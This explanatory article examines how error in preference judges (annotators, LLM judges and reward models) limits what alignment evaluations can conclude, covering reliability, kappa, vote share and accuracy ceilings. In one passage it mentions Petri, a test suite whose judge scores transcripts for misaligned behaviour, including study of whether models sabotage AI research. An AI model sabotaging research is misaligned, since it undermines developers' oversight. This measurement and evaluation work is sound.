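# How noisy preference judges limit what alignment evaluations can conclude

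## What is a preference judge, and what is error in its verdicts?

Much of what people want from a language model, such as a tactful email or a refusal that does not lecture the user, cannot be checked against a list of correct answers, so evaluators ask which of two answers is better. A preference judge gives that verdict. It can be a person, a language model instructed to compare answers, or a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to give each answer a score. Many evaluations of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it, rely on these verdicts.

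In a typical evaluation, models A and B answer the same 500 prompts, and a third model, the large language model (LLM) judge, picks the better answer each time. It picks A's answer on 270 prompts, so the evaluators report a win rate of 54%. Most readers will take this to mean that people prefer model A.

That inference could be wrong for several reasons. The 500 prompts are a sample, and another 500 could easily have given 52% or 56%. The judge might return different verdicts on the same answers the next day. Even if its verdicts never changed, they might differ from people's. And "people prefer model A" has two common meanings, and the winner can depend on which one is used.

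Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran an evaluation very similar to this one. It used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user queries, with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, once in each order. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three identical runs, on a scale where 50 is a draw. Although the score was fairly steady, the verdicts on 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another.

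### Who or what does the judging

Human annotators mostly supply training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these marks like the labels in a mathematics dataset, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward confident but wrong answers. People also judge finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote before learning the models' names.

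Annotators could not read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices and use it to score the rest. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when that push is strong, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to the other, so small scoring errors can have large effects.

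LLM judges are used mainly in benchmarks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed them in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) because human evaluation is slow and expensive. They described a pairwise form, in which the judge compares two answers, and a form in which it grades a single answer. Two widely used benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, use the pairwise form. In each, the judge compares every model with one fixed baseline model, on 500 prompts in Arena-Hard and 805 in AlpacaEval.

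Safety evaluations often use the single-answer form. In Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests from Anthropic, one model runs simulated scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to study whether models tend to sabotage AI research. A Petri judge sees one transcript at a time, but evaluators compare models by their scores, so the judge's errors matter in much the same way.

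### From scores to preferences: the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn their numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. For this gap of 0.8, the formula predicts that A wins 69% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. During training, each human label is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.37 for a label favoring A and 1.17 for a label favoring B, and training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. Leaderboards use the formula in reverse, to calculate scores from wins. A 54% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.16.

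The formula gives each answer a single score that applies to everyone. A predicted 69% preference for A could mean that 69 people out of 100 would always choose A and 31 would always choose B, or that each of the 100 would choose A about 69% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual training methods treat conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. Whether that is fair depends on why people disagree, which we can't tell from the formula.

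### Observed score, true score and error

Psychologists faced a similar problem with exams and personality tests long before language models existed. Their classical test model splits every measurement in two:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that would emerge if one could repeat the same measurement without end. The error is whatever separates a particular measurement from that average. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between the things measured:

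reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose a judge compares many models with the same baseline. The models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 36 and 9, so the reliability is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8. If the same judge, with the same error, scores models whose true win rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, reliability falls to 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5.

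*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient can easily mislead about a judge's errors. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge's reliability coefficient therefore means little unless that variation is reported with it.

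The true score is the judge's own long-run average, which need not be what people prefer. If a judge favours one model on every run, that bias is part of its "true" score, and a reliability coefficient will not detect it. Whether the long-run average matches what one meant to measure is a question of validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the corresponding distinction from the social sciences, where random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity.

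Yorke's reruns illustrate random error. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, with 56 moving towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. These shifts nearly cancelled, so the overall score barely changed. Close calls changed most often. A rerun changed the outcome of 43.4% of the prompts that another run had scored as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the clearest margins.

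Random error varies a great deal by judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four LLM judges ten times each at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped. Yorke's figure is higher, probably partly because the two models being compared were evenly matched, which leaves many close calls.

A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first makes a systematic error. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses this case to show that a judge can be perfectly consistent and still worthless. Two of the judges tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this bias. Both were almost perfectly consistent across reruns (a coefficient above 0.95), yet each favoured one of the two positions, picking it roughly 69% and 63% of the time, respectively.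 Evaluators can cancel this bias by showing every pair in both orders. If one model's answers always appeared in the favoured position, the bias would inflate its win rate, and adding prompts would not remove it.

In a less obvious case from Yorke's data, the judge had to return a verdict without reasoning first, and its prompt also left out several other instructions. This setup was much more repeatable than the default, with a rerun changing 5.6% of outcomes instead of 21.2%. But it gave GPT-4.1 mini an average score of 49.4, about level with the other model, while the default gave it 53.5, which puts it ahead. At most one of these averages can match what people would choose, and rerunning the judge can't show which, if either, does. That would require human labels, which Yorke did not have.

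### Sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa

When a judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response breaks a safety rule, it can wrongly say yes or wrongly say no. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. An error rate alone doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Zhu's judge erred on fewer than one verdict in twenty, but nearly all of its errors gave undeserved credit. It credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained.

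A single number combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses or always gives the same verdict has a J of 0. Judge error multiplies the true difference between two models' violation rates by J. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges identically.

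Their example compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them real violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%, for a J of 0.49. Accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. B is more accurate than A, at 90% against 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate here, with a J of 0.

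Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in another way. It compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach if each kept the same overall proportions of verdicts but handed them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person agree on 80% of pairs and each picks model A half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each picks A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.375.

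Kappa is suited to measuring how well two raters agree when neither is presumed to be right, as with two annotators. It is less suited to choosing a safety judge. Calculated from the counts in Collot and colleagues' example, kappa is about 0.38 for Judge A and 0.42 for Judge B, so choosing by kappa would favor Judge B, which would shrink real differences between models more.

### Two meanings of "people prefer model A"

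Sensitivity, specificity and J all require each item to have a correct verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explicitly assume that human disagreement is either absent or already resolved by some agreed procedure. For many preference questions, people disagree and no agreed procedure has resolved the disagreement, so evaluators have to decide what a judge's win rate is supposed to estimate.

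Suppose an evaluation has three prompts, and 90% of people prefer model A's answer on the first, 60% on the second, and 40% on the third. The average of these figures, 63%, is the vote share, the expected share of individual human votes that model A wins. The majority share is the share of prompts on which most people prefer A, which here is two out of three, or 67%.

Vote share and majority share are close here, but they can differ widely. If 51% of people preferred model A on every prompt, its vote share would be 51% and its majority share 100%. The two measures can also give different winners. If A's support on three prompts were 90%, 45% and 45%, it would get 60% of the votes but lose two of the three prompts.

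Which figure to use depends on the question. Vote share estimates how often a random user with a random prompt would choose A, while majority share gives one verdict per prompt but counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. The choice also affects training. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model fitted to individual votes would, under ideal conditions, rank answers by their average vote share against the other candidates. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, and a model fitted to those labels instead ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win.

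*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes genuine differences in how people read a task, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a choice on someone who finds either option reasonable. A 60–40 split can include all three, but only the genuine differences reflect what people want.

When an LLM judge gives one verdict per prompt, it is unclear whether its win rate estimates the majority share or the vote share. The win rate would equal the majority share if the judge always sided with the majority, and would approach the vote share if the judge picked each answer as often as a randomly chosen person would. Real judges do neither exactly. Even if the judge in the opening example matched the majority on all 500 prompts, making 54% Model A's majority share, Model A's share of the individual votes could lie anywhere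 between about 27% and 77%.

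## How often do people and judges agree?

Evaluators usually defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower figure from the same study, 63%, as a sign that human labels are noisy. It also cites a similar figure, 66%, for AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for simulating human feedback. Both figures from Zheng and colleagues are correct. They come from the same votes and differ in whether ties count.

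### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than crowdworkers. These labelers saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for one answer or for a tie. Each judged at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its preference changed with the order.

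The researchers defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen voters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first turn, two labelers agreed 63% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a labeler 66% of the time. Excluding comparisons in which either voter called a tie raised these figures to 81% and 85%. Results for the follow-up questions were similar, at 67% and 66% with ties, and 82% and 85% without.

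Leaving out ties removes most of the hard cases and reduces the comparisons between labelers from 721 to 479. Based on the reported percentages, two labelers gave the same verdict in about 454 of the 721 comparisons and about 388 of the 479, so they matched in only about 66 (27%) of the 242 discarded comparisons. The 81% therefore measures only how often two people agree when both have a preference.

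Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look better. Zheng and colleagues ran several LLM judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64% of the time and Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%. The gap probably shrank because Claude was very sensitive to the order of the answers. In a separate test with pairs of nearly identical answers, it kept its verdict after a swap only 23.8% of the time, against 65% for GPT-4. Each reversal counted as a tie, so leaving out ties removed many of the pairs that Claude couldn't judge consistently. This left 1,475 of Claude's comparisons and 1,944 of GPT-4's.

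### Converting agreement to kappa

Figures with and without ties also have different chance levels. Two voters who choose at random agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. Kappa corrects for this:

81% with two options: (0.81 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 0.62

63% with three options: (0.63 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.45

GPT-4's agreement with the labelers converts to a kappa of 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. These conversions assume that voters use every option equally often. This assumption is reasonable for the first and second answers if their order is random, but less so for ties. If labelers called a tie 20% of the time and split their other votes evenly, chance agreement would be 36%, and the kappa of 0.45 would fall to 0.42.

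The same percentage can therefore mean different things. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early set of preference data from Anthropic, also reports about 63% agreement, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers had to choose one of two answers, so chance agreement would be 50%, and 63% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26.

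### Does GPT-4 agree with people more than people do?

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4's 85% agreement with the labelers was higher than the labelers' 81% agreement with each other. The first figure rests on 859 votes and the second on 479. If all the votes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 859 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 479) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point lead would run from about −0.2 to 8.2 points, which just includes zero. In fact the votes are not independent, because they come from 58 people and 80 questions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. And on the follow-up questions with ties counted, the labelers were a point ahead.

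The comparison also favours the judge, as the paper's appendix explains. Suppose three labelers vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three labelers, or 67%. A judge can therefore exceed human–human agreement just by voting with the majority, as two of the labelers did.

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 and each labeler with the labelers' majority vote. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time and a labeler matched it 90% of the time. This comparison favours the labelers, because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority. Together, the results support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with these labelers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they are too weak to show that it agreed more often.

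When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. Labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have missed something at first, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Agreement depends on which pairs one picks

The 85% is an average over pairs of models, and the models in some pairs differed greatly in quality. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair, using only non-tied votes, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

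Part of that rise requires no skill from the judge. Suppose people prefer the stronger model's answer on 95% of prompts. A judge that also picks the stronger model on 95% of prompts, but cannot tell which prompts are the exceptions, will agree with people 0.95² + 0.05² of the time, or 90.5%. Evaluators mostly need judges to compare models that are close in quality, so the 70% is a better guide than the average. On a balanced two-way choice, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.4.

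Agreement between people also varies with the texts being compared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports how often its researchers agreed with each other about summaries of Reddit posts, excluding votes that expressed indifference. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. When they discussed the comparisons first, agreement reached about 95%. In the same dataset, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) found one pair of summaries on which 22 votes split evenly and another on which all 22 favored the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the difference in quality between two texts strongly influences how much people agree about them.

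Newer judges are still inconsistent when two answers are close in quality. Feng and colleagues had thirteen LLMs compare pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy condition, the answers to each question came from six models of very different strength. In the hard condition, all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges contradicted themselves about three times as often in the hard condition, and even the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did so in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were no more consistent, giving inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

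Reward models show a similar gap between benchmarks. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The models picked the preferred answer roughly 72–84% of the time on RewardBench, where many pairs contain a good answer and a clearly worse one, but only 56–63% of the time on PPE-P, which consists of Chatbot Arena votes.

### Agreement depends on who votes and what they are asked

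The choice of labelers can affect agreement as much as the choice of pairs. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of people labeled the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The AI labels matched those of trained in-house annotators 64% of the time, but those of annotators hired from the general public only 44% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, these are kappas of about 0.46 and 0.16. An evaluator could describe the same AI labels as moderately good or nearly worthless, depending on which group supplied the human labels.

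Selection and training probably explain some of the differences between older datasets. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Pairs of these labelers agreed 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter crowdworkers by agreement, and its rate was 63%.

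Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Presumably a single question leaves each person to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

Agreement also depends on whether researchers compare a judge with single votes or with a majority. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common of three labels raised the labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The same verdicts from a judge will usually match majority labels more often than they match single votes.

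### High kappas from filtered data

Some preference datasets have much higher reported agreement, often because their developers first removed much of the disagreement. Annotators in these datasets also rate how strongly they prefer an answer, so the developers report quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Labels two steps apart on the scale count four times as much as labels one step apart. A weighted kappa is therefore not directly comparable with the ordinary kappas above.

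*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports annotator agreement at each stage of filtering, which removed labels but did not change any. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale with no option for a tie, and their raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average label rounded to a draw, 22% of the sample, raised it to 0.878.

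Keeping only the three most similar labels can produce high agreement even when the labels are random. Suppose five annotators each choose between two answers by tossing a coin. At least three will always match, so the three labels kept will agree on every pair, and kappa will be a perfect 1. Real annotators agree much more than chance would predict, but this selection still inflates their measured agreement.

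The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), went through similar filtering, although its kappa still covers pairs whose average label rounded to a draw. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs and attributes it partly to the removal of outlying labels and contested pairs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness ratings of single answers also rose, from 0.465 to 0.706, after similar filtering and extra human review. Such filtering may be sensible for producing a clean training set, but it makes these kappas a poor measure of how often people agree.

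Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual annotations, including those that HelpSteer2's developers had filtered out. They derived each annotator's preference from the difference between the two ratings and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. For a second dataset, MultiPref, they found only 0.268. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each with two labels from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and about 26% of the labels are ties.

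Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged, ignoring those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Most of the disagreements they examined seemed to reflect taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. When a judge is used on ordinary, unfiltered prompts, people will probably disagree at similar rates about which answer is better.

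### How well do current judges do?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested ten LLM judges, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On 1,997 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the best judge matched the human preference 74.2% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 87% that GPT-4 achieved in 2023, because the 87% covered only the 1,944 of 3,066 comparisons without ties or reversals, while Yang and colleagues scored almost their entire sample.

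Judges were also compared with people on two other datasets. On PandaLM, a broad collection of pairwise comparisons, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, well below the 0.920 for people. On Judge's Verdict, in which judges sort technical answers into three grades, the best judge scored slightly higher than people, at 0.620 against 0.562. With only 200 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

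Researchers often use small samples when they validate a judge for their own project. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training, relies partly on Gemma 4 31B as a judge. Three crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer to each of 50 prompts, and the judge agreed with the majority 76% of the time. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from a mediocre 64% or so to a very good 88%.

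*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures whether AI assistants support their users' agency, includes a larger study that used scores instead of pairs. In it, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings for each. The judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.583 (alpha measures agreement, and 1 is perfect), while an individual crowdworker agreed with the average of the others at only 0.320. The confidence intervals are far apart, so this is much better evidence than MT-Bench provides that a judge can track the average opinion more closely than a typical person does.

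LLM judges may also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data in Chinese, two people agreed almost 80% of the time. People and LLMs agreed about 80% to 90% of the time, and LLMs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. High agreement among LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that any of them matches human preferences.

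The table below collects the main figures. In the MT-Bench rows, the kappas in brackets are conversions from the percentages. "Weighted" means quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Source and data | Who judged | Ties | Votes or items | Human–human | Judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries, 2020 | Trained labelers | Out | – | 72% | – |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Hired labelers | – | – | 72.6%; held-out group 77.3% | – |
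| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | Out | – | About 63% | – |
| AlpacaFarm, 2023, as cited by Feng and colleagues | People | – | – | 66% | – |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers | – | – | 61.65% overall; 69.00% helpfulness; 66.53% safety | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench, first turn, 2023 | 58 experts; GPT-4 | In | 721; 1,343 | 63% (0.45) | 66% (0.49) |
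| Same | Same | Out | 479; 859 | 81% (0.62) | 85% (0.70) |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Site visitors; GPT-4 | In | 3,066 | – | 64% |
| Same | Same | Out | 1,944 | – | 87% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 | Trained staff, outside annotators; AI labels | In | 209 | – | 64% with staff; 44% with outsiders |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Hired annotators | No tie option | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Weighted 0.489 raw; 0.878 filtered | – |
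| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Hired annotators, many of them specialists | No tie option | 40,476 pairs | Weighted 0.890 filtered | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref, 2025 | Experts and crowdworkers | In | About 10,000 pairs | Weighted 0.268 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2, 2025 | Hired annotators | In | About 12,000 pairs | Weighted 0.389 | – |
| *TaP*, 2025 | People; several LLMs | – | – | Almost 80% | About 80–90% |
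| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | 468 crowdworkers; o3 | Scores, not pairs | 900 responses | Alpha 0.320 | Alpha 0.583 |
| *SHARD*, helpfulness, 2026 | Three crowdworkers per pair; Gemma 4 31B | In | 50 pairs | Kappa 0.48 | 76%, against majority |
| Yang and colleagues, PandaLM, 2026 | People; best LLM judge | Majority ties out | 894 pairs | Kappa 0.920 | Kappa 0.753 |
| Yang and colleagues, Judge's Verdict, 2026 | People; best LLM judge | Grades, not pairs | 200 answers | Kappa 0.562 | Kappa 0.620 |
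| Yang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, 2026 | Site visitors; best LLM judge | – | 1,997 pairs | – | 74.2% |

The rows differ in their pairs, their labelers and their treatment of ties, so comparing values down a column is not a sound way to rank judges or datasets. Comparing people with a judge in the same row is safer when both assessed the same items. On PandaLM, people agree almost perfectly, and the best judge falls well short of that level. In *HumanAgencyBench*, individual crowdworkers agree only weakly with the rest, and o3 does better than they do. A judge that agrees with people as well as people agree with each other may therefore be very good, or the people may disagree a lot.

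## How accurate can a judge look when people disagree?

If 60 people out of 100 prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, a judge that picks A agrees with 60% of them, and no judge can do better on that pair. The average of this limit over all the pairs in a test is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any judge can reach when evaluators score it against one human label per pair. The ceiling is usually well below 100%. Evaluators can estimate a range for it using only the rate at which people agree with each other.

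### Calculating the ceiling

Let q be the share of people who prefer answer A in a pair, and let m = |2q − 1| be the margin between the two camps. An even split has a margin of 0, a 60–40 split 0.2, and a unanimous vote 1. Two randomly chosen people agree if both choose A or both choose B:

P(two people agree) = q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + m²) / 2

A judge does best by picking the more popular answer, and a randomly chosen person shares that choice with probability

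max(q, 1 − q) = (1 + m) / 2

Writing E for the average over all pairs:

human–human agreement a = (1 + E[m²]) / 2

accuracy ceiling = (1 + E[m]) / 2

Most studies report only a, which fixes the average of m² but not the average of m. Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so E[m] is at least 2a − 1. And because a variance cannot be negative, E[m] is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

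a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The table applies this to three agreement rates close to those of Anthropic's 2022 data, the InstructGPT labelers, and MT-Bench without ties.

| Human–human agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Votes that produce it | Highest possible ceiling | Votes that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 26% of pairs unanimous, 74% even | 75.5% | 75.5–24.5 on every pair |
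| 73% | 73% | 46% unanimous, 54% even | 84% | 84–16 on every pair |
| 81% | 81% | 62% unanimous, 38% even | 89% | 89–11 on every pair |

The ceiling on a judge's accuracy is lowest when people all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, because the judge has no majority to side with on the even splits. The ceiling is highest when every pair has the same moderate majority, because the judge can then side with the majority every time. Real data fall between these extremes.

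The formula assumes two options. If voters can also call a tie, the ceiling is the average share of votes for the most popular of the three verdicts. MT-Bench's 63% agreement with ties included is then consistent with a ceiling from 63% to 78%.

Agreement between humans is the lowest value that the ceiling on a judge's measured accuracy can take, but researchers have often treated it as the ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), however, cites simulations in which models outscored humans, 67% to 57%, on F1, a common accuracy measure.

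### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

A judge that always picks the more popular answer can agree with people up to 12.5 percentage points more often than people agree with each other. The gap is largest when people split 75–25 on every pair of answers. Two people then agree 62.5% of the time, while the judge agrees with any one person 75% of the time on average.

Such a judge may be no better than people at telling good answers from bad. If the 75% always prefer the longer answer, a judge that only counts words will reach the ceiling. The people were reporting their own preferences, so someone who likes the less popular answer has not necessarily made a mistake. They might also do better than 62.5% if evaluators asked them to guess what most others would choose.

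On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human labelers 85% of the time, while the labelers agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's higher score is unremarkable because a judge with no special insight could score up to 89%, depending on how the labelers' votes were distributed.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 language models and three trained annotators grade 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing each with a reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. Four models had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 with the annotators, and the paper classed them as "super-consistent". It says this could mean that the models are more reliable or that they oversimplify complex cases. A model that sided with the majority of the three annotators would also agree with them more than they agree with each other.

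A judge scored by its agreement with annotators gets no credit for being right when they are wrong. In the same study, the grades of Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.880 with the annotators' average grade, compared with 0.809 for the chat version of GPT-5. GPT-5 may be worse at this task, or it may have caught mistakes that the annotators missed, which would also lower its correlation.

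When people disagree a lot, the scores of good and bad judges also move closer together. If people split 60–40 on every pair, a perfect judge scores 60% and random guessing scores 50%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that experts and non-experts may then be impossible to tell apart. It calculates that anyone's chance of scoring above 80% on 100 or more such items is close to zero.

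### How often does the judge pick the majority's answer?

A judge that agrees with 85% of individual voters is not wrong about the majority 15% of the time, because some of those voters were in the minority. Suppose the judge picks the majority's answer with the same probability c on every pair, and its errors are unrelated to which person happens to vote. On a pair with margin m, it agrees with a random voter with probability (1 + (2c − 1)m) / 2. If j is the average judge–human agreement, then

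2c − 1 = (2j − 1) / E[m]

In the MT-Bench data, the judge agrees with a human vote 85% of the time (j = 0.85), and two humans agree with each other 81% of the time (a = 0.81). Let m be the gap between the majority and minority shares of human votes on a pair, and let c be the rate at which the judge picks the majority's answer. If every pair were equally contested, the average gap E[m] would be √0.62, or 0.787, and c would be (1 + 0.70/0.787)/2, or about 94%. If some pairs were more contested than others, E[m] would be smaller and c would be higher, reaching 100% when E[m] falls to 0.70.

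But judges probably err more often on contested pairs, and then this calculation can give far too high a figure. An error on a 51–49 pair only lowers the judge's agreement with people from 51% to 49%, while an error on a unanimous pair lowers it from 100% to zero. Suppose people split 51–49 on a fifth of the pairs and 94–6 on the rest, which gives human–human agreement of 81%. A judge that chooses at random on the close pairs and almost never errs on the others will agree with individuals 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did, but will match the majority on only 90% of pairs. Across all possible patterns of votes and errors, the two MT-Bench figures are compatible with a judge that matches the majority on anywhere from 79% to 100% of pairs.

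The MT-Bench researchers also compared GPT-4 with the labelers' majority vote and found 85% agreement, not 94%. This result is inconclusive because they had only about 3,000 votes for up to 2,400 comparisons (15 pairs of models on 80 questions, with two turns each), so most of the "majorities" were probably one or two people. Measuring accuracy against the majority properly requires many votes on each comparison.

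### Ceilings from small panels

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. The panels split 5–0 on 17.3% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. The researchers used the term "leave-one-out ceiling" for how often one designer would match the majority of the other four. They calculated it as the share of the panel on the winning side, which averaged 0.741. They warned that any accuracy above 0.78 on these data is very likely the result of leaked test data or mismatched labels.

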